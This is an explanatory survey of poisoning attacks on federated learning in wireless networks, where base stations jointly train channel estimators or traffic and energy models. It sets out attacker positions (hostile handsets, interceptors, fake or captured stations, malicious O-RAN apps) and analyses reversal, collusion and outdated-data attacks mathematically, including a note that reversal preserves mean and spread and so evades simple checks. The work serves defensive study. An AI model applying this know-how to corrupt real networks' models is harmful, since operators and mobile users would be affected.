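# Poisoning attacks on federated learning in wireless networks

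## How do base stations train a shared model, and what does it mean to poison it?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many machines, without moving the data. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data. It then sends only the resulting parameters (the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output) to an aggregator, which combines them into a shared model and sends it back to the clients. Google first proposed the method, and mobile-network researchers have adopted it for tasks such as estimating radio channels.

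Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of this process. An attacker adds false examples to some clients' data, or false parameters to what those clients send. Once the clients' contributions are combined, the damage reaches everyone who uses the shared model. Nearly everything researchers know about such attacks on mobile networks comes from simulation.

### Base stations, channels and pilots

A base station is the fixed radio equipment that connects phones to the rest of a mobile network. A macro base station covers a large area, typically from a mast or a tall roof. Small base stations, on lamp posts or inside buildings, each cover a small patch within that area.

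A radio signal usually reaches its receiver along several paths, some direct and some reflected off walls, vehicles or the ground. The copies arrive with different strengths and delays, and they reinforce or partly cancel one another. Engineers call the combined effect the channel. For one pair of antennas at one frequency, a single complex number *h* describes the channel. The magnitude of *h* gives the change in the signal's strength, and its angle gives the shift in phase. These numbers, collected over all antennas and frequencies, are the channel state information, or CSI. A base station uses CSI to undo the distortion in the signals it receives and to do beamforming, which means adjusting the signals from its antennas so that they add up at the intended handset.

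Neither end of the link can observe *h* directly, so the sender transmits a pilot signal *p* that the receiver already knows. What arrives is

$$y = hp + n,$$

where *n* is noise. The simplest estimator, least squares, divides what arrived by what the sender should have sent:

$$\hat{h} = \frac{y}{p} = h + \frac{n}{p}.$$

This is the simplest form of channel estimation. With many antennas the numbers become matrices, and better estimators also use statistics of the channel and the noise, but the principle is the same.

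A channel estimate soon becomes outdated. *Multi-Task Over-the-Air Federated Learning in Cell-Free Massive MIMO Systems* (2025) adopts a common simplification, which divides time and frequency into coherence blocks and treats the channel as constant within each one. The channel may change in the next block, so each block needs its own pilots, and the part used for pilots carries no user data. *Massive MIMO in Sub-6 GHz and mmWave* (Björnson, Van der Perre and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a station with 200 antennas that serves 20 handsets over 1,024 subcarriers (narrow slices of the band), with the channel constant across every 12 subcarriers. The station must estimate about 340,000 complex numbers each time the channel changes. If the channel stays constant for 50 milliseconds, that amounts to 6.8 million estimates a second.

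### Why higher frequencies make estimation harder

Millimetre-wave bands, from 30 to 300 GHz, have far more unused spectrum than the crowded bands below 6 GHz, but their channels change faster as a handset moves. The fine pattern of reinforcement and cancellation changes substantially once the handset moves an eighth of a wavelength, which is 12.5 millimetres at 3 GHz and 1.25 millimetres at 30 GHz. At the same walking speed, the coherence time is therefore ten times shorter at 30 GHz, and the station has to estimate the channel ten times as often.

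Path loss, the weakening of a signal as it travels, also increases. For antennas of fixed gain, it grows with the square of the frequency, so it is a hundred times greater at 30 GHz than at 3 GHz. An array that packs more small antennas into the same area can recover much of this loss, but obstacles are harder to overcome. Björnson and colleagues note that a human body can completely block a millimetre-wave path, and they cite measured losses of more than 40 decibels through a window, which leaves less than a ten-thousandth of the power.

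Researchers disagree about how far this undermines ordinary estimation. Fang, Han and Schotten (2024), in *Robust Federated Learning for Wireless Networks*, call conventional techniques impractical at these frequencies because the coherence time is so short. Björnson and colleagues are less concerned, because millimetre-wave signals arrive over few paths, so a few angles can describe the whole channel, and the small cells that use these bands will mostly serve people who move slowly. They consider hardware a more serious difficulty. Many millimetre-wave designs have fewer radio chains than antennas, so the receiver gets only a compressed view of the channel and has to sweep its beams in many directions.

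Sixth-generation (6G) mobile networks will probably rely on frequencies between the older bands and millimetre waves. *When 5G MIMO Scaling Breaks* (2026) lists 4.4–4.8, 7.125–8.4 and 14.8–15.35 GHz as the study bands on the agenda of the 2027 World Radiocommunication Conference. None of this is final. The standards body 3GPP settled the timeline for Release 21, the first release expected to define 6G, only in June 2026 (RCR Wireless, 2026). In ray-tracing simulations at five frequencies from 7 to 24 GHz, *Frequency-Adaptive Multi-Band Architecture for Upper Mid-Band MIMO Systems* (2026) found behaviour intermediate between that of the older bands and millimetre waves, and strongly dependent on the site. Pilots are a bottleneck here too. *Deep Learning-Based Joint Uplink-Downlink CSI Acquisition for Next-Generation Upper Mid-Band Systems* (2025) describes a widening gap between the few pilots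 available and the amount of probing the channel requires.

### Why train an estimator, and why share its parameters

A learned estimator is a neural network that takes the received pilots as input and returns the CSI. It can exploit regularities that a simple formula ignores, such as the typical layout of paths in a given kind of street. *Budget-Aware Federated Dual-Side Channel Estimation for Hybrid mmWave Massive MIMO* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared such a network with a standard statistical estimator in a simulated millimetre-wave system with a 64-antenna base station and four handsets. The squared error, relative to the channel's power, was about 23% with the statistical estimator and about 4% with the network.

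Training the neural network requires pairs of received pilots and correct channels, but in a live wireless network the correct channels are unknown. *Federated Learning for Channel Estimation in Conventional and RIS-Assisted Massive MIMO* (Elbir and Coleri, 2020) proposes that each handset run a conventional estimator for a while and store its output as the label for the pilots that produced it. The labels are therefore estimates, and the neural network can only be as accurate as they are.

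The trained network produces a new estimate whenever new pilots arrive, perhaps many times a second, without retraining. It needs retraining when the patterns it learned change. Fang and colleagues argue that high-frequency channels behave differently in different weather, so the model needs timely updates from recent data. This is a stronger argument for federated learning than the one from coherence time, because it holds even where conventional estimation still works.

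Collecting all the recent measurements in one place to update the model would take too much network capacity. Elbir and Coleri point out that a 10-millisecond frame of a 5 MHz fourth-generation signal carries only about 6,000 complex symbols, whereas a training set can contain hundreds of thousands. In their simulations, federated training needed roughly a sixteenth as much transmission as sending the raw data, with close to the same accuracy.

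Federated learning still requires a lot of communication. The neural network used by Chen and colleagues has 419,027 parameters. At 32 bits per parameter, each handset sends and receives 13.4 megabits each way in every round. With four handsets, reaching one of their accuracy targets took 1.93 gigabits, or about 18 rounds.

Privacy is the other reason to keep the data local, because channel measurements come from individual users' devices. Sharing parameters reveals less than sharing raw data, but Jung (2026) warns in *Federated Learning* that federated learning systems almost inevitably leak some private information.

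### One round of training

A round is one full cycle of local training and combination. With the standard rule, FedAvg (short for federated averaging), it runs as follows.

1. The aggregator sends the current shared parameters to the clients.
2. Each client runs the model on its own recent examples and computes the loss, usually the mean squared error (MSE): the average squared difference between the model's output and the label. It then shifts the parameters a little in the direction that lowers this loss, and repeats the step many times. In symbols, $\mathbf{w} \leftarrow \mathbf{w} - \eta \nabla \ell(\mathbf{w})$, where $\ell$ is the loss and $\eta$ the step size.
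3. Each client sends its new parameters to the aggregator and keeps its examples.
4. The aggregator averages what it has received, and the result is the shared model for the next round.

Fang and colleagues write the averaging step for *N* clients in round *t* as

$$\mathbf{w}_g^t = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{l_n}{\sum_{m=1}^{N} l_m}\, \mathbf{w}_n^t,$$

where $\mathbf{w}_n^t$ stands for the parameters from client *n*, $l_n$ for the number of examples that client holds, and $\mathbf{w}_g^t$ for the new shared parameters. A client with twice the data gets twice the weight. If ten clients hold 200 examples each, every one of them has a weight of 10%. If one of the ten holds 1,000 instead, its weight rises to 36%.

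In some systems, handsets send gradients (the directions and sizes of the proposed changes) instead of parameters. Elbir and Coleri do this to avoid retransmitting what the base station already has, and they weight all handsets equally. When each handset takes only one training step, averaging the gradients gives the same shared model as averaging the parameters.

Averaging doesn't limit how far a single client can shift the shared model. Suppose nine clients of equal weight send the value 1 for a parameter and a tenth sends 11. The shared value becomes 2, and if the tenth sends 101 instead, it becomes 11. Researchers have therefore designed robust aggregation, a family of combining rules that limit the influence of a minority of clients.

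### Which machines are the clients

Elbir and Coleri, and Chen and colleagues, study an arrangement in which phones are the clients and the base station is the aggregator. The measurements never leave the phone that made them, but the base station has to coordinate a changing set of phones that differ from one another and have limited computing power and battery life.

Fang and colleagues instead make small base stations the clients and put the aggregator in the macro base station above them. Each small station caches measurements from nearby handsets, trains on them and sends its parameters to the macro station. Fang and colleagues expect updates to be more reliable and timely because stations are fewer and easier to synchronise than handsets. The handsets no longer train anything, but they still send raw measurements to the nearest station.

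*Federated Learning Strategies for Coordinated Beamforming in Multicell ISAC* (2025) also uses data from outside the station to train a beamforming model, with base stations as clients. Each station sends pilots, and the users and neighbouring stations that receive them report channel estimates, which the station compiles into its training set. The design assumes that these estimates are accurate, and a poisoner would try to make them inaccurate.

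Small stations can also act as intermediaries. In *Hierarchical Federated Learning Across Heterogeneous Cellular Networks* (2019), the handsets do the training and each small station averages the results from its own neighbourhood. Fang and colleagues cite this paper as a precedent for training at small stations, but the small stations in it do no training.

Such a hierarchy makes training faster. *Collaborative Learning over Wireless Networks* (2021) describes a version in which the small stations average locally in every round and the network averages across neighbourhoods only at intervals. In the paper's simulation, this reached the same accuracy 5 to 7 times faster than having the macro station coordinate every handset directly. The speedup depends on the assumption that links between macro and small stations are 100 times faster than links to handsets.

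In more recent work, as Fang and colleagues describe it, the base station and the handsets each train a model on their own data, and the station combines the results. This leaves the system open to both kinds of attack, because an attacker could tamper with a handset's parameters or with the data the station has gathered.

### What it means to poison the model

Data poisoning corrupts the examples a client trains on. In Jung's notation, the attacker replaces an input **x** and its label *y* with **x** + Δ**x** and *y* + Δ*y*. For a channel estimator, that means false pilots, false CSI or both. The client then runs the normal training procedure but learns bad parameters, even though no one has broken into it.

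Model poisoning corrupts the parameters that a client sends. The attacker may control the client or its link to the aggregator, and can replace the parameters with any values. This gives the attacker much more control than planting false examples in the client's training data. With ten clients of equal weight, an attacker can move a shared parameter by 1 by sending a value that is off by 10. An attacker who can only plant false examples has to change the parameter through the client's own training, where the remaining genuine examples counteract the false ones.

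Wan, Qu and colleagues (2023) rank planted-response attacks similarly in their survey, *Data and Model Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Wireless Federated Learning*. Attacks that work through data are weaker and easier to remove, while those that work through parameters are stronger and stealthier but require more from the attacker.

The distinction between the two is not always clear. Fang and colleagues observe that if an attacker surrounds one small station with enough hostile handsets, the effect resembles that of a malicious client, even though nobody has tampered with the station. This is a concentrated attack, while a widespread attack spreads the false data over most or all stations.

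In either case, the damage spreads to other devices. Jung gives the example of three devices in a chain, each exchanging parameters only with its neighbours. False data at one end distort that device's update, then its neighbour's, and one step later the update of the device at the far end, even though its own data are clean. In a network with a central aggregator, the damage reaches every client at once through the next shared model.

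Attackers also have different goals. Some try to make the model fail for everyone, which Jung calls a denial-of-service attack. This attack pushes the parameters towards values that give poor predictions on ordinary data. An operator can notice it by keeping a set of trustworthy measurements aside, because the model's mean squared error on that set goes up.

A backdoor is a response that the attacker plants for chosen inputs only. The model performs normally on all other inputs, so its accuracy on ordinary test data doesn't reveal the backdoor. Wan and colleagues identify this as the main obstacle to detection. They define backdoors for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. A classifier with a backdoor puts any input containing the attacker's trigger in the wrong category. A channel estimator returns numbers, so the equivalent would be an estimator that works well except when a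 particular pattern appears in the pilots, in which case it returns CSI chosen by the attacker.

Poisoning is easier to detect when clients have similar data. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when they follow the same distribution at every client, and non-IID when the distribution differs between clients, as Elbir and Coleri expect of channel measurements from users in different places. With non-IID data, an honest client can send unusual parameters simply because its surroundings are unusual, and Wan and colleagues warn that this makes an attack harder to distinguish from ordinary variation.

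Operators can train models for other tasks in the same way. A traffic forecaster uses records of past demand to predict how much data each cell will carry over the coming minutes or hours. An energy-saving controller uses current or predicted demand to decide which cells to switch off when few people need them, and which to switch back on. Bad CSI from a channel estimator weakens the link to a handset, but a traffic forecast that is too low could lead a controller to switch off a cell that people are about to need.

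## Who could insert false data or false updates?

An attacker could interfere at any point between the aggregator and the handsets that measure the channel, or corrupt the software that controls the stations.

| Attacker's position | What the attacker must know | What the attacker can alter | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile handsets | At most their own channel measurements | The channel data those handsets report | Enough devices near each target station |
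| Interceptor between handset and small station | Anything from nothing to the exact CSI, depending on the false data | Reports that pass through the interceptor | Equipment near each target station |
| Captured small station | The station's own data and the current shared model | The station's data and every parameter it sends | A break-in at each station |
| Fake station | The initial and current shared models | Every parameter the fake station sends | Cheap equipment, plus credentials that the network accepts |
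| Compromised control software | Whatever the software can read | Data that other programs use, or the local model itself | Little money, but the operator has to install the software |

Researchers disagree about which of these attackers are realistic. Fang and colleagues think attackers are unlikely to capture a base station and see the risk in its data sources. *Poisoning Attacks on Deep Learning based Wireless Traffic Prediction* (Zheng and Li, 2022) assumes that some stations are hostile but do not work together. *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based Wireless Traffic Prediction* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) argues that fake stations cost less than captured ones. *Intelligent Attacks and Defense Methods in Federated Learning-enabled Energy-Efficient Wireless Networks* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) starts from compromised control applications at several small stations.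 These researchers' simulations cannot settle the disagreement because each one begins after the attacker has gained access.

### Handsets and interceptors

A hostile handset can report false channel data, which the station stores alongside the genuine measurements. An interceptor between a handset and its station can alter or replace reports on the way, with the same result. Both are forms of data poisoning, and neither requires access to the station.

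Fang and colleagues consider three kinds of false data, and an interceptor needs different knowledge for each. It can send the same channel state information (CSI) every time without knowing anything about the real channel. To send outdated CSI, it must have stored earlier reports. To reverse each value around the average, it must know the current CSI exactly and process it before passing it on. Reversal is easier for a hostile handset, which can measure its own channel.

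Interception is harder between the small stations and the macro station, where Fang and colleagues expect dedicated links to protect the parameters.

The main drawback of using handsets is that an attacker needs many of them. Fang and colleagues test their defences in a simulation where 200 of 1,000 handsets are hostile. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (2026), a survey of data in open radio networks, describes a botnet, or large group of infected phones, that falsifies the measurements it reports. A botnet would save the attacker from buying so many handsets and would already have phones in many cells, although the attacker could not choose where they were. Ordinary malware might not be enough to falsify CSI, because a phone's modem produces the channel reports and normal apps cannot rewrite them.

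### Why a crowd of handsets resembles a hostile station

An example network has ten small stations with 100 handsets around each, and every handset provides two measurements per round. These figures match the averages in Fang and colleagues' simulation. If 200 of the 1,000 handsets are hostile and evenly spread, a fifth of every station's data is false. If all 200 gather around one station while the honest ones stay evenly spread, that station serves 280 handsets, and 400 of its 560 measurements (71%) are false.

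FedAvg then adds to the damage, because it gives more weight to clients with more data. The crowded station's weight rises from 10% to 28%, while each of the others falls to 8%. Because the crowded station's parameters are badly corrupted, the result is close to what would happen if someone had taken over the station.

The extra weight depends on the combining rule. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues give every station the same amount of memory for training examples, so all stations count equally. The crowded station would then keep its weight of 10%, although most of its data would still be false.

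Many handsets still give an attacker less control than a hostile station would, because the 160 genuine measurements counteract some of the false ones during training. The station's operator can also check the stored data for anomalies, or notice that one small cell suddenly has more than three times as many users as its neighbours.

A widespread attack is harder to arrange because the attacker needs devices near most or all of the small stations. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that this takes significant resources, but argue that drones make it too plausible to ignore. Each cell in the Milan data that Zhang, Fang and colleagues use is a square about 235 metres across, which a drone flying at 10 metres per second would cross in about 24 seconds.

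But speed alone would not give the drone much influence. In the example above, one handset supplies two of the 200 measurements a station collects in a round. To falsify a fifth of the data in every cell, a single drone would have to imitate about 20 handsets and visit every cell in each round. Fang and colleagues set the share of hostile devices directly in their simulation, so it does not show how many drones an attacker would need or what they would cost.

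### Real stations in hostile hands

Zheng and Li make 20 of 100 stations hostile. Each hostile station knows its own traffic records and the shared model, but not the other stations' data or updates. Zheng and Li suggest that hostile stations could eavesdrop on the model, because encrypting it separately for each client would require too much computation. That computational limit is doubtful for 100 stations, since mobile networks already encrypt traffic separately for each handset. A station that takes part in the training doesn't need to eavesdrop anyway, because it receives the model.

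The paper rules out collusion among hostile stations because it would require extra communication, and the resulting delays might make the server suspicious. But anyone who had broken into 20 stations could give them all the same instructions in advance, and the simulated attack effectively does this. Ruling out collusion limits what the stations know about one another, but they still push the shared model in a similar direction without exchanging messages, because each begins by reversing the previous change to it.

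The assumption that an attacker can break into 20 stations is more demanding. Zhang, Fang and colleagues call it unrealistic that an attacker could readily take control of genuine stations, and Fang and colleagues also consider it unlikely. Neither group supports this with data on how often attackers have succeeded.

Evidence from South Korea suggests that attackers can get into operators' own systems. Government-led investigators found malware on 94 servers at the operator KT and on 28 at its competitor SK Telecom, according to Asia Business Daily's *KT Liable for Penalty Fee Waiver Due to Security Lapses* (2025). The data leaked from SK Telecom included the authentication keys of most of its more than 23 million subscribers. These findings weaken any argument that relies on operators keeping intruders out, but they do not show that anyone could have altered a base station's training, because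 the infected machines were servers.

An attacker may already have legitimate access to the network. *Rogue Cell* (Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues, 2025) describes a network in which several companies run different cells and one company is dishonest. Its station has valid credentials and serves real users. The company also has a motive, because operators may be paid according to how many handsets their cells serve.

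Mobile operators already share network equipment. Aizikovich and colleagues cite indoor small cells that four operators share in the United Kingdom, and agreements between Deutsche Telekom and Telefónica in Germany and between Vodafone and Orange in Spain. These examples show that companies depend on one another's equipment, but not that any of them has cheated.

In the simulated attack, a cell submitted false performance reports to a model that decides which station should serve each handset, and gained 248.5% more handsets than it would have by reporting honestly. This attack deceives a model in use rather than poisoning its training, but a dishonest operator with a station among the clients could also poison the training. The operator would not need to break in, though it would risk its contracts and reputation if its partners found out.

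### Could a fake station pass as a client?

Zhang, Fang and colleagues have the attacker add fake stations, which avoids the problem of capturing existing ones. A fake station could be a simple network device running open-source software or an emulator. It needs only the initial and current shared models, and does not need to know how the aggregator combines updates or what the honest stations have sent. In the simulations, fake stations make up 5% to 40% of all stations, with a default of 20%.

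Their cost estimate covers the equipment and the skill needed to run it, but not admission to the network. A fake station that tricks nearby phones into connecting does not gain access to the shared model. To poison the model, it must also convince the operator to admit it, because the aggregator has to send it the current parameters and accept the ones it returns. The threat model does not include a step where the aggregator checks who is joining.

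A recent fraud at KT shows how weak such checks can be. It involved femtocells, very small base stations for homes and offices with poor reception. According to PIPC (2026), South Korea's privacy regulator, attackers copied the credentials of lost KT femtocells into their own devices. These devices had access to KT's internal network from October 2024 to September 2025. Phones connected to them, and the attackers intercepted payment codes sent by call or text message. KT discovered the unusual access only after customers complained about fraudulent payments.

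KT had allowed femtocells to remain valid for ten years. It did not restrict the internet addresses they could connect from, so it accepted connections from other operators' networks and from abroad. All of its femtocells used the same certificate, the digital credential that identifies a device to the network, so copying it was enough to get in, according to Asia Business Daily's *KT Knew of 43 Malware-Infected Servers but Failed to Report* (2025). The manufacturer had also given subcontractors certificates and server addresses without proper security controls.

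KT argued that the attack was unprecedented and hard to foresee. *개인정보위, KT에 과징금 539.8억* (안, 2026) reports that the regulator disagreed, saying that researchers had warned about femtocells for years and that basic access controls would have prevented the fraud.

The case shows that a fake station can pass as genuine for almost a year when the operator's checks are poor. It did not involve federated learning, however, and a station with access to the network is not necessarily enrolled as a training client, since an aggregator could keep its own list of approved stations.

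How much harder an admission check would make the attack depends on whether stations share a credential. If all stations use one certificate, a single theft could let in many fakes. If each station has its own, the attacker would need about 20 stolen credentials for the 20 or so fakes in the default simulation, and the operator could look for any credential in use at two places at once. Adding fake stations might then be no easier than capturing real ones.

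### Compromised control software

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues study an energy-saving application for small stations. They assume that an attacker has compromised the application at more than one station and can change the local model's parameters during training. The attacker cannot see the honest stations' parameters directly, only the shared model, which gives it one new sample to imitate per round. The paper does not explain how the attacker got into the application.

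Research on open radio access networks, or O-RAN, suggests some ways false data or updates could be inserted. In a traditional network, one vendor supplies both the hardware and software of a base station. O-RAN divides the station into components that different vendors can supply, and adds controllers that run third-party applications. Applications called xApps make decisions within about 10 milliseconds to one second, while rApps handle slower tasks such as saving energy.

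A malicious xApp could corrupt training data without breaking into a station. *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* (2025) assumes the app can read and write a database it shares with other apps, and cites an O-RAN security study that found no robust authentication for such databases. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (2025) also notes that some apps may have legitimate permission to write to part of the database, so they can influence another app's model without touching its parameters. It gives a group linked to a national government as an example of a possible attacker.

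An attacker could also plant a backdoor in a pretrained control model before an operator installs it. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) notes that many operators can't afford to train a good control model themselves, which has created a market for pretrained ones from outside vendors and public repositories.

Sources disagree about the cost of fake stations. *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* lists enrolling them among the more resource-intensive attacks, while Zhang, Fang and colleagues call them cheap. The two estimates probably include different things, since enrolling a station means getting past the network's checks as well as buying equipment. *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* also describes malicious xApps as needing minimal money, but that leaves out the work of persuading the operator to install the app or exploiting a weakness in the platform.

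An xApp could have a much wider reach than a single station. Aizikovich and colleagues explain that one controller can oversee several stations and hundreds or thousands of handsets. If the stations' training data passed through the controller's shared database, one malicious xApp could carry out a widespread attack without drones or a botnet.

The open design also has security advantages. *Security and Privacy in O-RAN for 6G* (Liang and Zhang, 2026) notes that open interfaces give attackers more places to attack, but that operators can isolate and update a faulty component without replacing the whole system. The paper cites an industry forecast of about 1.3 million open base stations by the end of the decade, so both the risks and the advantages could become more common.

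The amount of research on xApps is a poor guide to how likely such attacks are. Villa, Guerra and colleagues (2026), in *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN*, compared the threats listed in O-RAN's specifications with published experiments. The specifications list 77 threats to the controller that runs xApps, and most experiments concentrate on that controller and its apps. Villa and colleagues attribute this partly to convenience, since open-source versions of the controller and public test systems are available. Four papers account for 23 of the 27 known software flaws in their collection, which suggests that few people are looking for such flaws.

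Channel estimation mostly takes place in the distributed unit, the component that processes radio signals in real time and handles pilots and raw channel measurements. xApps usually receive only summaries of network performance, so a malicious xApp is better placed to attack traffic forecasting or energy saving than channel estimation. To corrupt a channel estimator from inside an open station, an attacker would probably need access to the distributed unit. The specifications list 47 threats to this unit, but Villa and colleagues found very few experiments that test them.

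## How do false measurements corrupt a shared channel estimator?

An attacker who attaches false channel state information (CSI) to ordinary pilots can make honest stations train the shared estimator on incorrect labels. Fang and colleagues simulated three such attacks, carried out by hostile handsets or by interceptors between handsets and stations.

### Three kinds of false CSI

In an outdated attack, hostile devices report CSI that was correct at some earlier time. In a collusion attack, they all report the same CSI. Collusion may make the model collapse, so that it outputs nearly the same estimate whatever pilots it receives, or it may steer the model towards an output the attacker wants.

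In a reversal attack, hostile devices reflect each true value *y* about the mean *m*, reporting 2*m* − *y* instead. If the true values are 2, 4 and 9, the mean is 5 and the devices report 8, 6 and 1. The mean and spread stay the same, so checking those two statistics would not reveal the attack. Collusion, in which the devices all report the same values, is easier to notice because hundreds of handsets in different places would not have identical channels.

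*Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) used an earlier form of reversal against regression models, which predict numbers instead of categories. With outputs scaled between 0 and 1, the attack began by replacing *y* with 1 − *y*. It then adjusted the inputs and outputs of the false examples step by step to increase the model's error. Fang and colleagues' attackers make no such adjustments, so a better-informed attacker could probably do more damage with the same number of handsets.

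Other attacks disturb the pilots while a trained model is in use, without changing its training data. *Defensive Distillation based Adversarial Attacks Mitigation Method for Channel Estimation* (2022) describes attackers who add a small disturbance to an estimator's input, in the direction that most increases its error. In *Adversarial Pilot Injection Against AI-Based CSI Feedback in FDD Massive MIMO Systems* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues simulate a transmitter that sends a disturbance while the base station sends its pilots. The handset estimates its CSI from the mixture, then compresses and reports it, so the report contains the wrong CSI even though it arrives without transmission errors.

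An attacker using about 40% of the pilots' energy raised the error in the base station's channel state information to 121% of the channel's power, compared with 9% for random interference. The attacker needed full knowledge of the neural network but not of the current channel.

This kind of damage lasts only as long as the disturbance, whereas poisoned parameters stay in the model after the attacker has left. A disturbance could also poison the model if handsets label their training examples with the output of a conventional estimator, as Elbir and Coleri propose. Disturbing the pilot signals would then put false labels into the data of honest handsets.

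### How a false label changes the fit

To explain why the three attacks differ, Fang and colleagues use a simplified estimator that multiplies its input by a weight, so that the prediction is *wx*. For *A* examples, the mean squared error and its gradient are

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{A}\sum_{\alpha=1}^{A}(w x_\alpha - y_\alpha)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial\, \mathrm{MSE}}{\partial w} = \frac{2}{A}\sum_{\alpha=1}^{A} x_\alpha (w x_\alpha - y_\alpha).$$

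Training moves *w* against the gradient, so each example changes *w* in proportion to *x*(*y* − *wx*). For the same input, a label twice as far from the prediction changes *w* twice as much.

A one-parameter model, though far simpler than a real estimator, illustrates the effect of false measurements. Suppose the true relation is *y* = *x*, so the correct weight, or slope, is 1. The inputs vary widely and symmetrically around zero, and the attacker falsifies the labels of a randomly chosen share *r* of the examples.

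With reversal, the false label for *x* is −*x*. A genuine example pushes the slope up by *x*²(1 − *w*), and a reversed one pushes it down by *x*²(1 + *w*). Training settles where the two balance:

$$(1-r)(1-w) = r(1+w) \quad\Rightarrow\quad w = 1-2r.$$

With collusion, every false label is the same constant *c*, and a false example contributes *cx* − *wx*². Positive and negative inputs make the *cx* terms cancel, which leaves only a pull towards zero:

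$$(1-r)(1-w) = rw \quad\Rightarrow\quad w = 1-r.$$

If the attacker falsifies 20% of the labels, the slope *w* falls to 0.6 with reversal and to 0.8 with collusion. The squared error on genuine data is (1 − *w*)² times the average of *x*², so it is 16% of that average with reversal and 4% with collusion. In this illustration, reversal causes four times the squared error of collusion, whatever fraction of the labels the attacker falsifies.

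The factor of four assumes that the model can change only its slope. A neural network can also shift all its outputs up or down, and colluding handsets would then shift them by *rc*. That adds *r*²*c*² to the error, so collusion becomes worse than reversal once *c* exceeds about 1.7 times the root-mean-square size of a true label. The damage therefore depends on *c*, which Fang and colleagues do not specify. An extreme value would be easier to spot.

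The effect of outdated CSI depends on its correlation *ρ* with the current CSI. The fitted slope is 1 − *r*(1 − *ρ*), so it stays close to 1 when the old and current values are almost the same and falls to 1 − *r*, as it does with collusion, when they are unrelated.

Fang and colleagues conclude from the gradient that reversal works regardless of how varied the data are, but collusion weakens as the data become more varied. The cancellation in the illustration shows why, because it fails when a station's inputs are all close together.

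### Does the argument apply to neural networks?

Because a neural network is more flexible than a straight line, it can sometimes learn false examples without getting worse at genuine ones. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, found that an earlier attack failed against nonlinear models for this reason. The attack's false examples had extreme inputs that are rare in genuine data, so a model could learn the false answers for those inputs and still predict correctly for the rest.

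One attack keeps ordinary inputs but moves each output to the opposite end of its permitted range. The false examples contradict genuine ones, so no model can fit both. Adding 2% of such examples to a dataset for predicting doses of the blood thinner warfarin raised the average error by a median of 29% across seven kinds of model.

Reversal and collusion create the same kind of contradiction because both pair ordinary pilots with false CSI. The warfarin results also fit the gradient explanation. Huber regression, one of the seven models, limits how much a large error can affect the gradient, and its error rose by less than 1%.

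The attacker in the warfarin test could choose which examples to falsify, and picked the ones it could change the most. Hostile handsets have less choice, so the 2% figure is weak evidence of how many handsets an attacker would need.

### The simulated network

Fang and colleagues simulate 1,000 handsets, ten small stations and one macro station over ten rounds. In each round, the ten stations together hold about 2,000 examples, with 170 to 230 at each station when there is no concentrated attack. The hostile share of handsets ranges from 0% to 50%, whereas poisoning studies before 2018 rarely exceeded 20%, according to *Manipulating Machine Learning*.

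The experiments compare three arrangements: hostile handsets spread over all the stations, hostile handsets gathered around one station, and central training, in which a single machine trains on all the data. The two federated arrangements use FedAvg without any defence.

The estimator is a convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights, called filters, across its input. Its three layers have 24, 8 and 1 filters, each covering a patch of 5 by 5 values. It has about 5,600 parameters, compared with more than 400,000 in the network of Chen and colleagues. The network is first trained on 200 clean examples, and the stations then continue to train it on the data they collect.

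The data are synthetic and come from an example program for fifth-generation (5G) networks, MathWorks' *Deep Learning Data Synthesis for 5G Channel Estimation*. Each example covers a single 5G time slot, as a grid of 612 subcarriers by 14 symbols (the successive short transmissions that make up the slot), for one transmitting and one receiving antenna. By default, the program draws a new random channel for each example, with:

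- one of five standard patterns of signal delay
- a delay spread of up to 300 nanoseconds
- a maximum frequency shift from movement of between 5 and 400 Hz
- a signal between one and ten times as strong as the noise.

The program interpolates between pilots to make the network's input. The label is the exact simulated channel, which a real station could never observe. Fang and colleagues mention "specific settings" without listing them, so their ranges may differ from these defaults.

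This setup limits what the results can show. In a live network, honest labels would also contain errors, so false ones might stand out less. The default subcarrier spacing is 30 kHz, which 5G uses in its lower bands, although millimetre waves are the paper's main reason for using a learned estimator. The simulation has only one antenna at each end, so it cannot test how bad estimates affect beamforming.

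The 200 clean examples are also very few compared with the 16,384 that MathWorks used to train its own ready-made network for the same task. A more thoroughly trained estimator might be harder to corrupt, although enough rounds of training on false data could still degrade it.

### What the attacks did

Reversal did the most harm in all three arrangements, as expected from the gradient. Outdated CSI reduced accuracy only slightly. Collusion did much more damage in federated training than in central training. Fang and colleagues attribute this difference to the small and less varied dataset at each station.

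The effect of collusion was also less predictable. It fluctuated widely during training in a later test, which used a different combining rule and in which 20% of the handsets, spread across all the stations, were hostile. Fang and colleagues again point to the variety of the data as an explanation.

They explain the weak effect of outdated CSI by its strong correlation with the current CSI. That depends on how old it is. A standard formula, used in *On the performance of Active STAR-RIS-Assisted Cell-Free Massive MIMO Systems* (2025), gives the correlation after a time *t* as

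$$\rho(t) = J_0\!\left(\frac{2\pi v f t}{c}\right),$$

where *v* is the handset's speed, *f* the carrier frequency and *c* the speed of light. The Bessel function *J*₀ starts at 1, falls to zero and then swings back and forth around zero in ever smaller waves.

For a person walking at 1.5 metres per second, CSI that is one millisecond old has a correlation with current CSI of 0.998 at 3 GHz and 0.79 at 30 GHz. After ten milliseconds, the correlation is 0.79 at 3 GHz and −0.18 at 30 GHz. In the one-parameter illustration with *r* = 0.2, ten-millisecond-old CSI lowers the slope to 0.96 at 3 GHz and 0.76 at 30 GHz, and the 30 GHz slope is slightly worse than the slope under collusion.

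The finding that outdated CSI is nearly harmless may therefore not hold at the frequencies the paper is about, especially if the attacker stores reports for seconds or minutes. *Sparse Channel Acquisition in Aging Fluid Antenna Systems* (2026) similarly warns that honest receivers that treat old CSI as current ignore the effect of movement, which can bias the choice of antenna position.

Old CSI does harm only when it is paired with new pilots. If an interceptor replays an old report with its original pilots, the pair is still a correct example of how pilots relate to CSI, though it may be less relevant to current conditions.

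### Do the crossing error curves show that an attack is undetectable?

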